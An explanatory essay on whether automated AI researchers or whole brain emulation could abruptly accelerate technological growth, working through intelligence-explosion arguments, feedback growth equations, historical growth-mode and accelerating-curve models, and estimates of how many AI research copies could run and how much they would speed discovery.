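# Could AI researchers or whole brain emulation abruptly accelerate technological growth?

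## What would a phase transition in technological growth be?

A phase transition in technological growth would be a lasting change in how technology advances that begins when some quantity crosses a threshold. The term comes from physics, where it describes changes such as steadily heated water starting to boil. For about two centuries, technology has advanced at a fairly steady pace, and countries that started late have often caught up with the leaders. Some researchers and company heads expect that pattern to end once software can do research.

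The case for an abrupt acceleration is that research labour could become copyable. People have always done the research, and they take decades to raise and train and cannot be copied. An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that does a human researcher's work without human help, would be a file, and anyone with the file and spare hardware could start a second one the same day. The same would hold for a whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as it would. Neither exists yet in that full sense. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treated the two together and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied by either route. According to Econlib (2008), the economist Robin Hanson expects emulation to be the route.

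### The image and the older argument

The picture that most people now have in mind comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of fast copies, and called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has kept using the phrase, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he believed the world would face such a country within a year or two. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, retold the image as a "country of Einsteins sitting in a data center" and doubted that current methods would produce even one Einstein.

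The underlying argument dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that people would need to invent nothing further after the first such machine. He believed that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he declined to guess on what principles.

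Good believed the explosion would "unquestionably" come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opens a long study of the subject with Good's paragraph and adds that many people have since questioned this claim. They have good grounds, because the definition guarantees a better designer, and so at least one improvement, but doesn't specify how large the next improvement will be or how long it will take. If each round of redesign gains half as much as the round before (1, then 1/2, then 1/4), the machines keep improving forever, but their total gains never exceed 2. Good needed a further premise about returns to conclude that better machines would lead to an explosion, and most of the later dispute is about that premise.

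### Four things that people call a discontinuity

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), who is sceptical of the whole hypothesis, describes its predicted outcome as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". "Discontinuity" can mean many things, as can "singularity", for which Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature, including "phase transition". For growth, it helps to distinguish four possibilities. Each is easiest to picture by comparison with a level of technology that rises by 5% a year and so doubles about every 14 years.

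A jump in level is a sudden gain after which growth continues at the old rate. If technology were advancing by 5% a year, a discovery that tripled its level overnight would put the world about 22 years ahead of schedule, and it would stay that far ahead. Steady growth can also look like a jump to observers. Sandberg formalises Yudkowsky's sketch of this, in which machine intelligence rises linearly from far below the human range. Observers notice little until it enters that range, and because the range is narrow, it soon rises above it.

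With a one-off speed-up, growth rises to a higher rate and then stays there or falls back. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the simplest case, in which AI progress follows the same path it would have followed with human researchers alone, only ten times faster. Amodei's forecast also describes a one-off speed-up. In passages excerpted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is roughly a tenfold speed-up. He is "very skeptical" of getting a century's worth in a single year, and he rejects the idea that the world would be transformed within days. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect on science will be smaller than one might imagine, because experiments, data and human institutions would limit the pace.

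Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. It means that the growth rate itself keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, stay fixed. The definition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate and a rise that levels off at a new constant rate. The condition about inputs matters because, if AI progress speeds up while companies are also buying far more chips each year, the chips may explain all of the speedup.

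The last kind is singular growth, which in the mathematical model would reach infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that people now loosely call any rapid take-off of AI a "Singularity", even when the mathematics contains no singularity. In Tadepalli's model, accelerating growth is also singular, but Ord shows that growth can accelerate without being singular. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, where A is the level of capability, capability outgrows every exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

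Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord compares the models to exponential growth, which often fits the early part of a process well, until some limit bends the curve into an S. Sandberg makes a similar point against economists who choose their equations to rule out infinite knowledge in finite time. He argues that a model may describe several decades accurately and fail afterwards.

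### One equation and three futures

Much of this fits into a single equation, which Ord and Sandberg both discuss:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of technology, or of an AI system's capability. The left side is the rate at which A improves, and k sets the initial pace. The feedback exponent p (Ord writes it as r, Sandberg as φ) measures how much the level already reached helps or hinders further improvement. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate of improvement, so A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so the percentage growth rate rises as A does.

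If A starts at 1 and k is 0.05 a year, all three versions begin growing at 5% a year. For p = 0.5, the solution is √A = 1 + 0.025t, with t in years. For p = 1, it is A = e^(0.05t). For p = 1.5, it is 1/√A = 1 − 0.025t. The right-hand side of this last equation reaches zero at t = 40, so A has no finite value then.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
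| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

After ten years the three columns are still too close for rough data to distinguish. By year 39 the growth rate at p = 0.5 has fallen to about 2.5% a year, while at p = 1.5 it has risen from 5% to 200%, reaching 10% in year 20 and 20% in year 30. Nearly all of the total gain at p = 1.5 comes in the last few years before the asymptote.

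In this equation, the effect of a jump or a speed-up also depends on p. A jump changes A but leaves k and p alone. Under steady growth (p = 1), tripling A at the start only makes A reach each later level 22 years sooner, whereas at p = 1.5 it moves the asymptote from year 40 to year 23. A one-off speed-up changes k. If k is multiplied by ten at p = 1, A reaches 7 after 3.9 years instead of 39, but growth is still exponential. At p = 1.5, the asymptote arrives in year 4. Someone who knows that AI has made research ten times faster, but doesn't know p, can therefore predict rather little about what comes next.

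### How far the comparison with physics goes

In physics, a phase transition has a threshold beyond which the same input has a different effect. Heat raises the temperature of water until it reaches the boiling point, and then more heat turns the water into steam. In the equation, the threshold is at p = 1. Sandberg quotes work by the physicist Didier Sornette that interprets a singularity in a growth model as a critical point signalling "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime", without implying that anything becomes infinite. On this interpretation, the asymptote in year 40 means that some other process must take over before then.

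But the comparison is loose, and it is misleading in one respect. Water changes visibly between 99 °C and 101 °C, whereas growth at p = 0.99 and at p = 1.01 looks almost the same at first. With the same starting values, A reaches 6.9 and 7.2 respectively after 39 years, and the asymptote of the faster curve is 2,000 years away. Crossing the threshold completely changes the distant future, but it barely affects the near future unless p is well above 1. Ord concludes that measurements of AI capability are too rough to show whether p is above or below 1 if its true value is anywhere near 1.

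There is also no agreed way to measure technological progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in a roughly straight line by Elo rating, the usual scale of playing strength. But that scale is logarithmic, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Nothing about chess makes one of these the correct measure of ability. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on such a choice of scale, but whether it is singular depends on the choice much less, because if a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm.

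A threshold can also appear without feedback. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. AI's contribution is at first too small to noticeably affect the total. Once it rivals the human contribution, the total's growth rate rises towards that of AI labour. In an invented example, human labour starts at 100 units and grows by 4% a year, while AI labour starts at 0.1 units and grows tenfold a year. With both rates constant, the total rises by 5% in the first year, 13% in the second and 80% in the third, then multiplies more than fivefold in the fourth.

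That would be a phase transition by any reasonable definition, with AI's share of research as the quantity that crosses a threshold. The fast growth might not sustain itself, though. If AI labour grows mainly because companies keep adding hardware, the fast growth will last only as long as they keep buying it. A surge in research labour also doesn't translate directly into technology, since ten times the effort may yield far less than ten times the discoveries.

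### Growth and catching up

Convergence means that the technological or economic gap between a leader and a follower shrinks over time, and divergence means that it widens. People who expect a phase transition often expect convergence to end with it, but either could happen without the other.

Suppose a follower reproduces everything the leader does, exactly one year late. Under steady growth of 5% a year, the leader is always about 5% ahead. After a one-off speed-up to 50% a year, the lead widens to about 65% and stays there. On the accelerating curve with p = 1.5, the leader is 10% ahead in year 20, 21% ahead in year 30 and four times as far along in year 39. The lead in capability keeps growing on this curve even though the follower is still only one year behind. Ord warns that AI systems which improve their successors would widen the gap in this way between a leading system and a rival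 a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

However, the lag itself could shrink or grow. A follower that obtained the leader's software would catch up as soon as it had the machines to run it, no matter how fast the leader's technology was growing. And a leader that kept its methods secret, or denied others the necessary chips, could stop them from catching up even while frontier technology kept growing at the same 5% a year.

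## Has the pace of growth ever jumped before?

The world economy grows far faster now than it used to. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while a doubling in the farming era took about nine centuries. Economists disagree about how growth sped up. Robin Hanson divides history into a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Michael Kremer and David Roodman describe growth that accelerated more or less continuously, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as bumps on one long curve. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, Hanson's view corresponds to p = 1 with a few jumps in k, and Kremer and Roodman's to a fixed k with p above 1.

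### A sequence of growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a characteristic interval. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) extended the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output back two million years, giving him 54 data points. He then looked for a small number of exponential curves that would reproduce the series when combined, and found that three were enough.

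| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time looks wrong, since world output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The difference comes from how he joined the curves. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, his formula for the total is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). With a = 1, the formula simply adds them. With a large a, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is abrupt. With a close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for industry.

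Only the farming transition is sharp in Hanson's preferred fit. The industrial transition is so gradual that it doesn't reach its midpoint until 2020. By his formula, annual growth rises from about 1% in 1800 to 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000, which is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. He suggests that the transitions differ because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

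To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. He adds a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so hunting was a 152-fold speed-up. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. An alternative fit, which adds four exponentials, gives doubling times from two and a half weeks to four years.

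Hanson's best-known figures come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He used rounded doubling times of 250,000 years, 900 years and 15 years, with speed-ups of about 250-fold and 60-fold. If the next transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster and the economy would double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter range roughly follows from the 6.3-year doubling time in his older paper. Hanson thinks whole brain emulation could trigger such a transition, though his forecast relies only on the pattern of past growth. He is more cautious in the abstract of the paper's final version, where he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century.

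Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, compared with the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode formula predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. With the parameters in the table, the same formula implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled.

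### One accelerating curve

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the long speed-up with a feedback loop. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) splits the loop into two steps: more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. The first step works because using an idea doesn't use it up, so each idea can benefit the whole population. The second step holds in what economists call a Malthusian world, where population growth soon absorbs any extra income and most people stay near subsistence.

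In the simplest version, each person adds a fixed percentage to technology, so technology grows at the rate cP, where P is the population and c is a constant. If the population is always as large as technology can feed, the population grows at the same rate, and dP/dt = cP². This is the feedback equation with p = 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 1,000 years, the next two take 500 and 250, and infinitely many doublings fit within 2,000 years.

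Kremer reports that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of history. He also compared societies that had no technological contact and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison helps because data for the world as a whole can't separate the effect of population from the effect of anything else that rose over time.

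The population figures in DeLong (1998), which largely follow Kremer's, show both the pattern and how irregular it is. The growth rates below are averages calculated from these figures.

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
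| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

The growth rate tends to rise with population, but in the first millennium AD it fell to about a third of its previous level, even though the population had more than tripled over the millennium before.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) allows for such irregularity by adding random shocks to a model of world output since 10,000 BC, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. Its best estimate of the feedback exponent is about 1.55, close to the p = 1.5 column in the earlier table. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When the simulations started from 2019, the median one reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95%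 range of 16 years either way.

Roodman doesn't take the date literally, but he sees the result as a sign that self-reinforcing growth is unstable. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Actual population soon diverged from the curve.

Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation. He fitted his model to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reaches the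 opposite conclusion from a graph of output against doubling time, where the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and has no settled view. Roodman's test deserves more weight because it estimates how large a deviation would arise by chance alone.

### Why the loop stopped

Kremer's loop requires higher income to lead to population growth. In the last century or so, families in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and had halved by 2020. New technology still raised income per person, but the number of people who could have ideas no longer grew to match.

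In principle, the loop could have continued through money instead of births. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. In the first generation it doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so in the second generation each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

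Actual growth has not followed this course, and all four of Roodman's observations since 1990 are lower than his model predicts. One reason may be that a richer economy no longer produces more labour, and another that new ideas have become harder to find. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, labour and technology grow at fixed rates that the economy doesn't influence, and growth settles at a constant percentage. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, finds that such models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. An economy could then build more workers as it builds more machines, which would restore the feedback loop between output and labour.

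### How much of the record is guesswork

Most figures for the period before 1500 are rough reconstructions, and the rival studies share many of them. DeLong inferred early output from population, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence. He took his population figures from Kremer, who had relied on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years after 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong warns, in the copy of his paper at Equitable Growth, that agreement with other authorities doesn't make his numbers correct.

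Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive, as far as he could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also tested whether population growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution, using a regression on data up to 1700. He assumed the growth rate was proportional to population raised to some power and estimated that power, where 0 means steady growth and 1 is Kremer's prediction. The confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.5 includes steady growth and excludes Kremer's value, but its upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for output. Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on the result, given the quality of the data.

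He also warns that using the full record can mislead. If growth had been zero until 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, the same regression would still yield a power above zero. A power above zero therefore shows that growth increased at some point, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show whether growth had been accelerating for ten thousand years.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who replied to Garfinkel, defends continuous acceleration but accepts that the early data are weak. He notes that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for AD 1 could change the conclusion. DeLong's figures support this. Average growth rises from 0.04% a year before AD 1 to 0.06% between then and 1500 if the population in AD 1 was 170 million, but falls from 0.04% to 0.03% if it was 255 million.

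There is even less evidence for Hanson's hunting mode. It relies on population estimates of 10,000 two million years ago, about half a million some 750,000 years ago, and 4 million in 10,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, which over two million years averages one about every 230,000 years. Any path between the two endpoints, however jagged, would give the same average. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and says that his hypothesis needs relatively smooth growth in human capacity throughout the forager era. But radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado imply that hunter-gatherers there grew by about 0.04% a year for some 7,000 years, doubling every 1,700 years. If foragers could multiply that fast for that long, Hanson's average doubling time of 224,000 years probably conceals spurts and collapses.

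Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies of other regions, which often show population surges at different dates, followed by stagnation or decline. The researchers tend to link the surges to intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. Christiano distrusts the method because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave for archaeologists to find.

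### Did the industrial take-off have its own causes?

If the industrial revolution had particular causes, growth may have risen once for reasons that won't recur. Garfinkel finds this at least as consistent with the evidence as a long acceleration. Before the industrial revolution, farming made up most of the economy, and nearly all energy came from plants, animals and wind. Most people had no education, and organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Garfinkel doubts that a model can ignore these differences and explain growth mainly by population. He argues that Kremer's theory, if stretched a little unfairly, implies that hunter-gatherers as numerous as today's population would soon have innovated faster than modern societies do.

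As an example of such a cause, he summarises the economic historian Robert Allen's argument. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had cheap coal to run them. These conditions made sustained research profitable, perhaps for the first time anywhere. Industrial growth then spread to other countries, but so unevenly that a wide gap opened between rich and poor ones.

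Christiano objects that growth was already speeding up between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. Garfinkel agrees about the timing but attributes part of the earlier surge to the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. Christiano's second objection is harder to answer. If many separate changes drove the take-off, they should have arrived at different times and produced gradual acceleration, unless something made them coincide. Garfinkel replies that they did occur within the same few centuries and that some caused others, but he concedes that no existing account of this causal chain is quite satisfying.

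The growth-mode reading also has a theoretical gap. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, requires the beginnings of industry to have been present and growing since the Stone Age. Hanson's possible solution is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would make the arrival of industry a true phase transition. But nobody in the exchange could point to a simple equation that produces such episodes from the state of the economy. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

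### Is another jump due?

Hanson's figures don't support a date for the next growth mode. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, his preferred fit would have it end in 1976 or 1996, but no new mode began at either date. He gets 2072 by using the growth of brains as the guide instead, but that measures brain size rather than world output. The smooth curves have missed dates too. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a curve fitted to growth between 1300 and 1950 reaches infinity in the late twentieth century.

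The size of a further jump is almost as uncertain. The record of world output gives only two ratios between growth modes, 246 and 144. If a third transition came and its ratio were drawn from the same distribution as these two, it would have only a one in three chance of falling between them.

Still, the record counts against assuming that growth will stay as it is. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the industrial revolution than in any earlier phase, whether it accelerated continuously or changed mode. Davidson's report concludes from this only that people who distrust every detailed model of growth should still give some probability to its pace rising greatly again. Garfinkel would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50% simply because there have been two, but he attaches no date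 to it, and this is only one of the perspectives he weighs.

Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum that world growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, with no visible acceleration from any single invention. He argues that most industries are too small a part of the economy for even a spectacular improvement in one to change the overall growth rate. He names human labour as the exception, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and every industry depends on workers.

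## What would millions of copies of a brilliant researcher do to the pace of discovery?

Once one automated researcher exists, the number of copies that can run is the available computing power divided by what each copy needs. A company could add researchers by buying more chips or by finding a way to run each copy on fewer of them. Tadepalli compares such efficiency gains to population growth, because they add researchers even if the hardware stays the same.

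The published estimates of the number of copies are for future systems, since current AI agents still fail at open-ended research, as Buntz (2026) reported in July in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

### Counting the copies

The millions of copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would run on the hardware used to train the original, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated a much larger number and explained his calculation in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

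Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. Renting one A100 costs about $1 an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner supposes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He reserves half of them for experiments, which leaves about 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents". Because these would work day and night, they would put in as many hours as 400 million people with a 40-hour week. By comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million human researchers.

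The least certain number in this calculation is the 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner calls a rough order of magnitude. At that rate, an hour of a researcher's thought costs 18 cents. He also assumes that the price per token of the best models stays about the same as the models improve. If an automated researcher needed 10,000 tokens to do what a person does in a minute, the same chips would run only one million human-equivalents. That would still be thousands of times the few hundred researchers and engineers he counts at a leading AI lab, so his argument could hold even if 100 tokens a minute is a large underestimate.

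A lab could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that the hardware for k³ copies could instead run one copy k² times as fast. With k = 5, a lab would replace 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast. Aschenbrenner starts from copies at about five times human speed and ends up with about one million copies at about 100 times human speed. But he seems to count the initial speed twice. If copies at five times human speed do the work of 100 million people, there are only 20 million of them, and the trade leaves 160,000. Running at 125 times human speed, those would do the work of 20 million people, four-fifths less than before the trade.

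He expects better software to remove much of this cost. A year after the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was about ten times faster and did about as well on reasoning tests. He thinks automated researchers would quickly find similar gains, and predicts 100 million of them working at 100 times human speed soon after AI research is automated.

### What duplicated effort costs

A hundred million researchers would make discoveries less than a hundred million times as fast as one, because some would have the same idea at the same time and others would spend their time finding out what everyone else was doing. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and they usually model it by assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, researchers don't get in each other's way. Doubling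 the pace takes four times as many researchers if λ = 0.5, and sixteen times as many if λ = 0.25.

| λ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 32 |

The table shows the immediate effect. As the researchers use up the easier discoveries, the pace falls again unless their number keeps growing.

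Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make AI software progress about ten times faster, far less than most of this table would allow. That speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.17. His main reason, rather than duplicated work, is a shortage of computing power for experiments, because the copies would have no more of it than the human researchers had. He credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling objection to expecting even this much. Universities already employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, who contribute little to progress at the leading labs, so it is unclear why more researchers would help. University researchers may well contribute little because they lack hardware, but that would support Bradbury's point, since millions of copies would have to share one lab's chips.

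No one has measured λ well. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, following a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and cite other work suggesting that it is above 0.5. According to Bloom and colleagues, the effective number of researchers in the world rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. The additional researchers may have duplicated one another's work, the remaining discoveries may have been harder, or both. λ is hard to measure because the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

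### Why speed can do what numbers cannot

Suppose a proof requires ten steps, each step takes a mathematician a month, and nobody can begin a step before the previous one is complete. Ten thousand mathematicians would still need ten months, unless one of them found a shortcut. A single mathematician working at 100 times human speed would need about three days.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) draws the same distinction in discussing how one could tell that human-level AI was within reach of a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Money speeds up the work if researchers can try several approaches to an obstacle at once, and one failure then does little harm. It generally helps much less if the sub-problems have to be solved one after another.

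The more that researchers duplicate one another's work, the better it is for a lab to use its chips to run a few very fast ones. If faster thought speeds up every step, the pace of discovery is proportional to speed multiplied by N^λ. In Steinhardt's trade, speed rises by a factor of k² and N^λ falls by a factor of k^(3λ), so discovery speeds up whenever λ is below 2/3. With k = 5 and λ = 0.5, the lab gains a factor of 25 from speed and loses a factor of 11 from having fewer copies, so it makes progress about 2.2 times as fast as before. With λ = 0.75, it loses a factor of 37 and ends up slower.

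However, faster thought doesn't shorten the wait for a drug trial or a telescope. Even research done entirely on computers involves waiting. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in training an AI model depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab train more models side by side, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. If an experiment takes a week and planning it takes another week, a researcher who plans 100 times faster completes the cycle in just over a week instead of two.

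### Copying the best researcher

A country that expands its research workforce usually has to hire less able people, because many of the most able people are already researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect to this decline in average ability. Copying a researcher wouldn't lower average ability, since the millionth copy would be as able as the first, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ may be closer to 1 for automated researchers than it has been for people.

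Whom to copy also matters a great deal if researchers differ widely in productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million copies of Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind many of the company's most important advances. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, tries to quantify the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much discovery gains from additional ability as distinct from additional people.

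In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what would change if genius stopped being scarce. Questions in the model lie along a line, and people know the answer to only the one in the middle. Routine workers guess the other answers from the known one. At a distance d from the known answer, their work is worth 1 − d/q, and beyond the distance q their guesses are so unreliable that they should decline to answer. Geniuses work out exact answers at a cost that rises with the square of the distance, so their work is worth 1 − ηd², where η (eta) sets how fast that cost rises.

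Suppose q = 0.25 and η = 2. Right next to the known answer, a genius adds nothing over a routine worker. At a distance of 0.25, the routine worker's contribution is zero, while the genius still contributes 0.875. At the end of the line, 0.5 away, the genius contributes 0.5. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions just at the edge of what routine workers can handle and leave more distant questions unanswered.

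With an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, the manager can assign them the questions that nobody had time for. In the long run, they also replace the routine workers if they are efficient enough. The model assumes that AI geniuses are at most as efficient as human geniuses, so the human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage is greatest. In this model, the main benefit of abundant genius is that a wider range of questions gets answered.

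But the model can't show how fast knowledge would grow. Its geniuses produce "ephemeral" answers, which don't become starting points for further questions. Each question goes to only one worker, so no work is duplicated. The questions also come from outside the model, so nobody has to think of good ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, take a more modest view of the technology, treating it as a tool that helps scientists search through many possible combinations.

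Unlike newly hired researchers, copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same possibilities. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Trammell considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but he expects developers will eventually be able to make a team of AI systems more varied than a human team, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

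Recent publications show a hint of this problem. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers from a large online archive and found that the number per year had grown fastest in AI research. Titles and abstracts in that field had also become more alike since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The papers didn't seem to contain more results, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. This is weak evidence about automated researchers, because people wrote these papers with AI assistance at most, and abstracts would also become more alike if many people moved to the same popular topic.

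### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most explicit forecast for technology as a whole. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI systems grows 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of given ability falls about tenfold a year. The number of copies that companies could run therefore grows about 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Their factor of "more than 500" is the ratio of these two growth rates and doesn't measure how much research AI does today.

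Their argument begins when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they think likely within two decades. To work out what happens next, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

A is again the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. With their value of 2.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to less than a fifth unless research effort rises. If effort grows by 4% a year and λ is 0.75, the equation gives steady technological growth of 1.25% a year. Over a century, that makes technology about 3.5 times as productive.

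To fit this century's technological progress into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Research effort must first rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because the easier discoveries run out ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that if effort rises smoothly, without the initial jump, it has to double roughly every year, an increase of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

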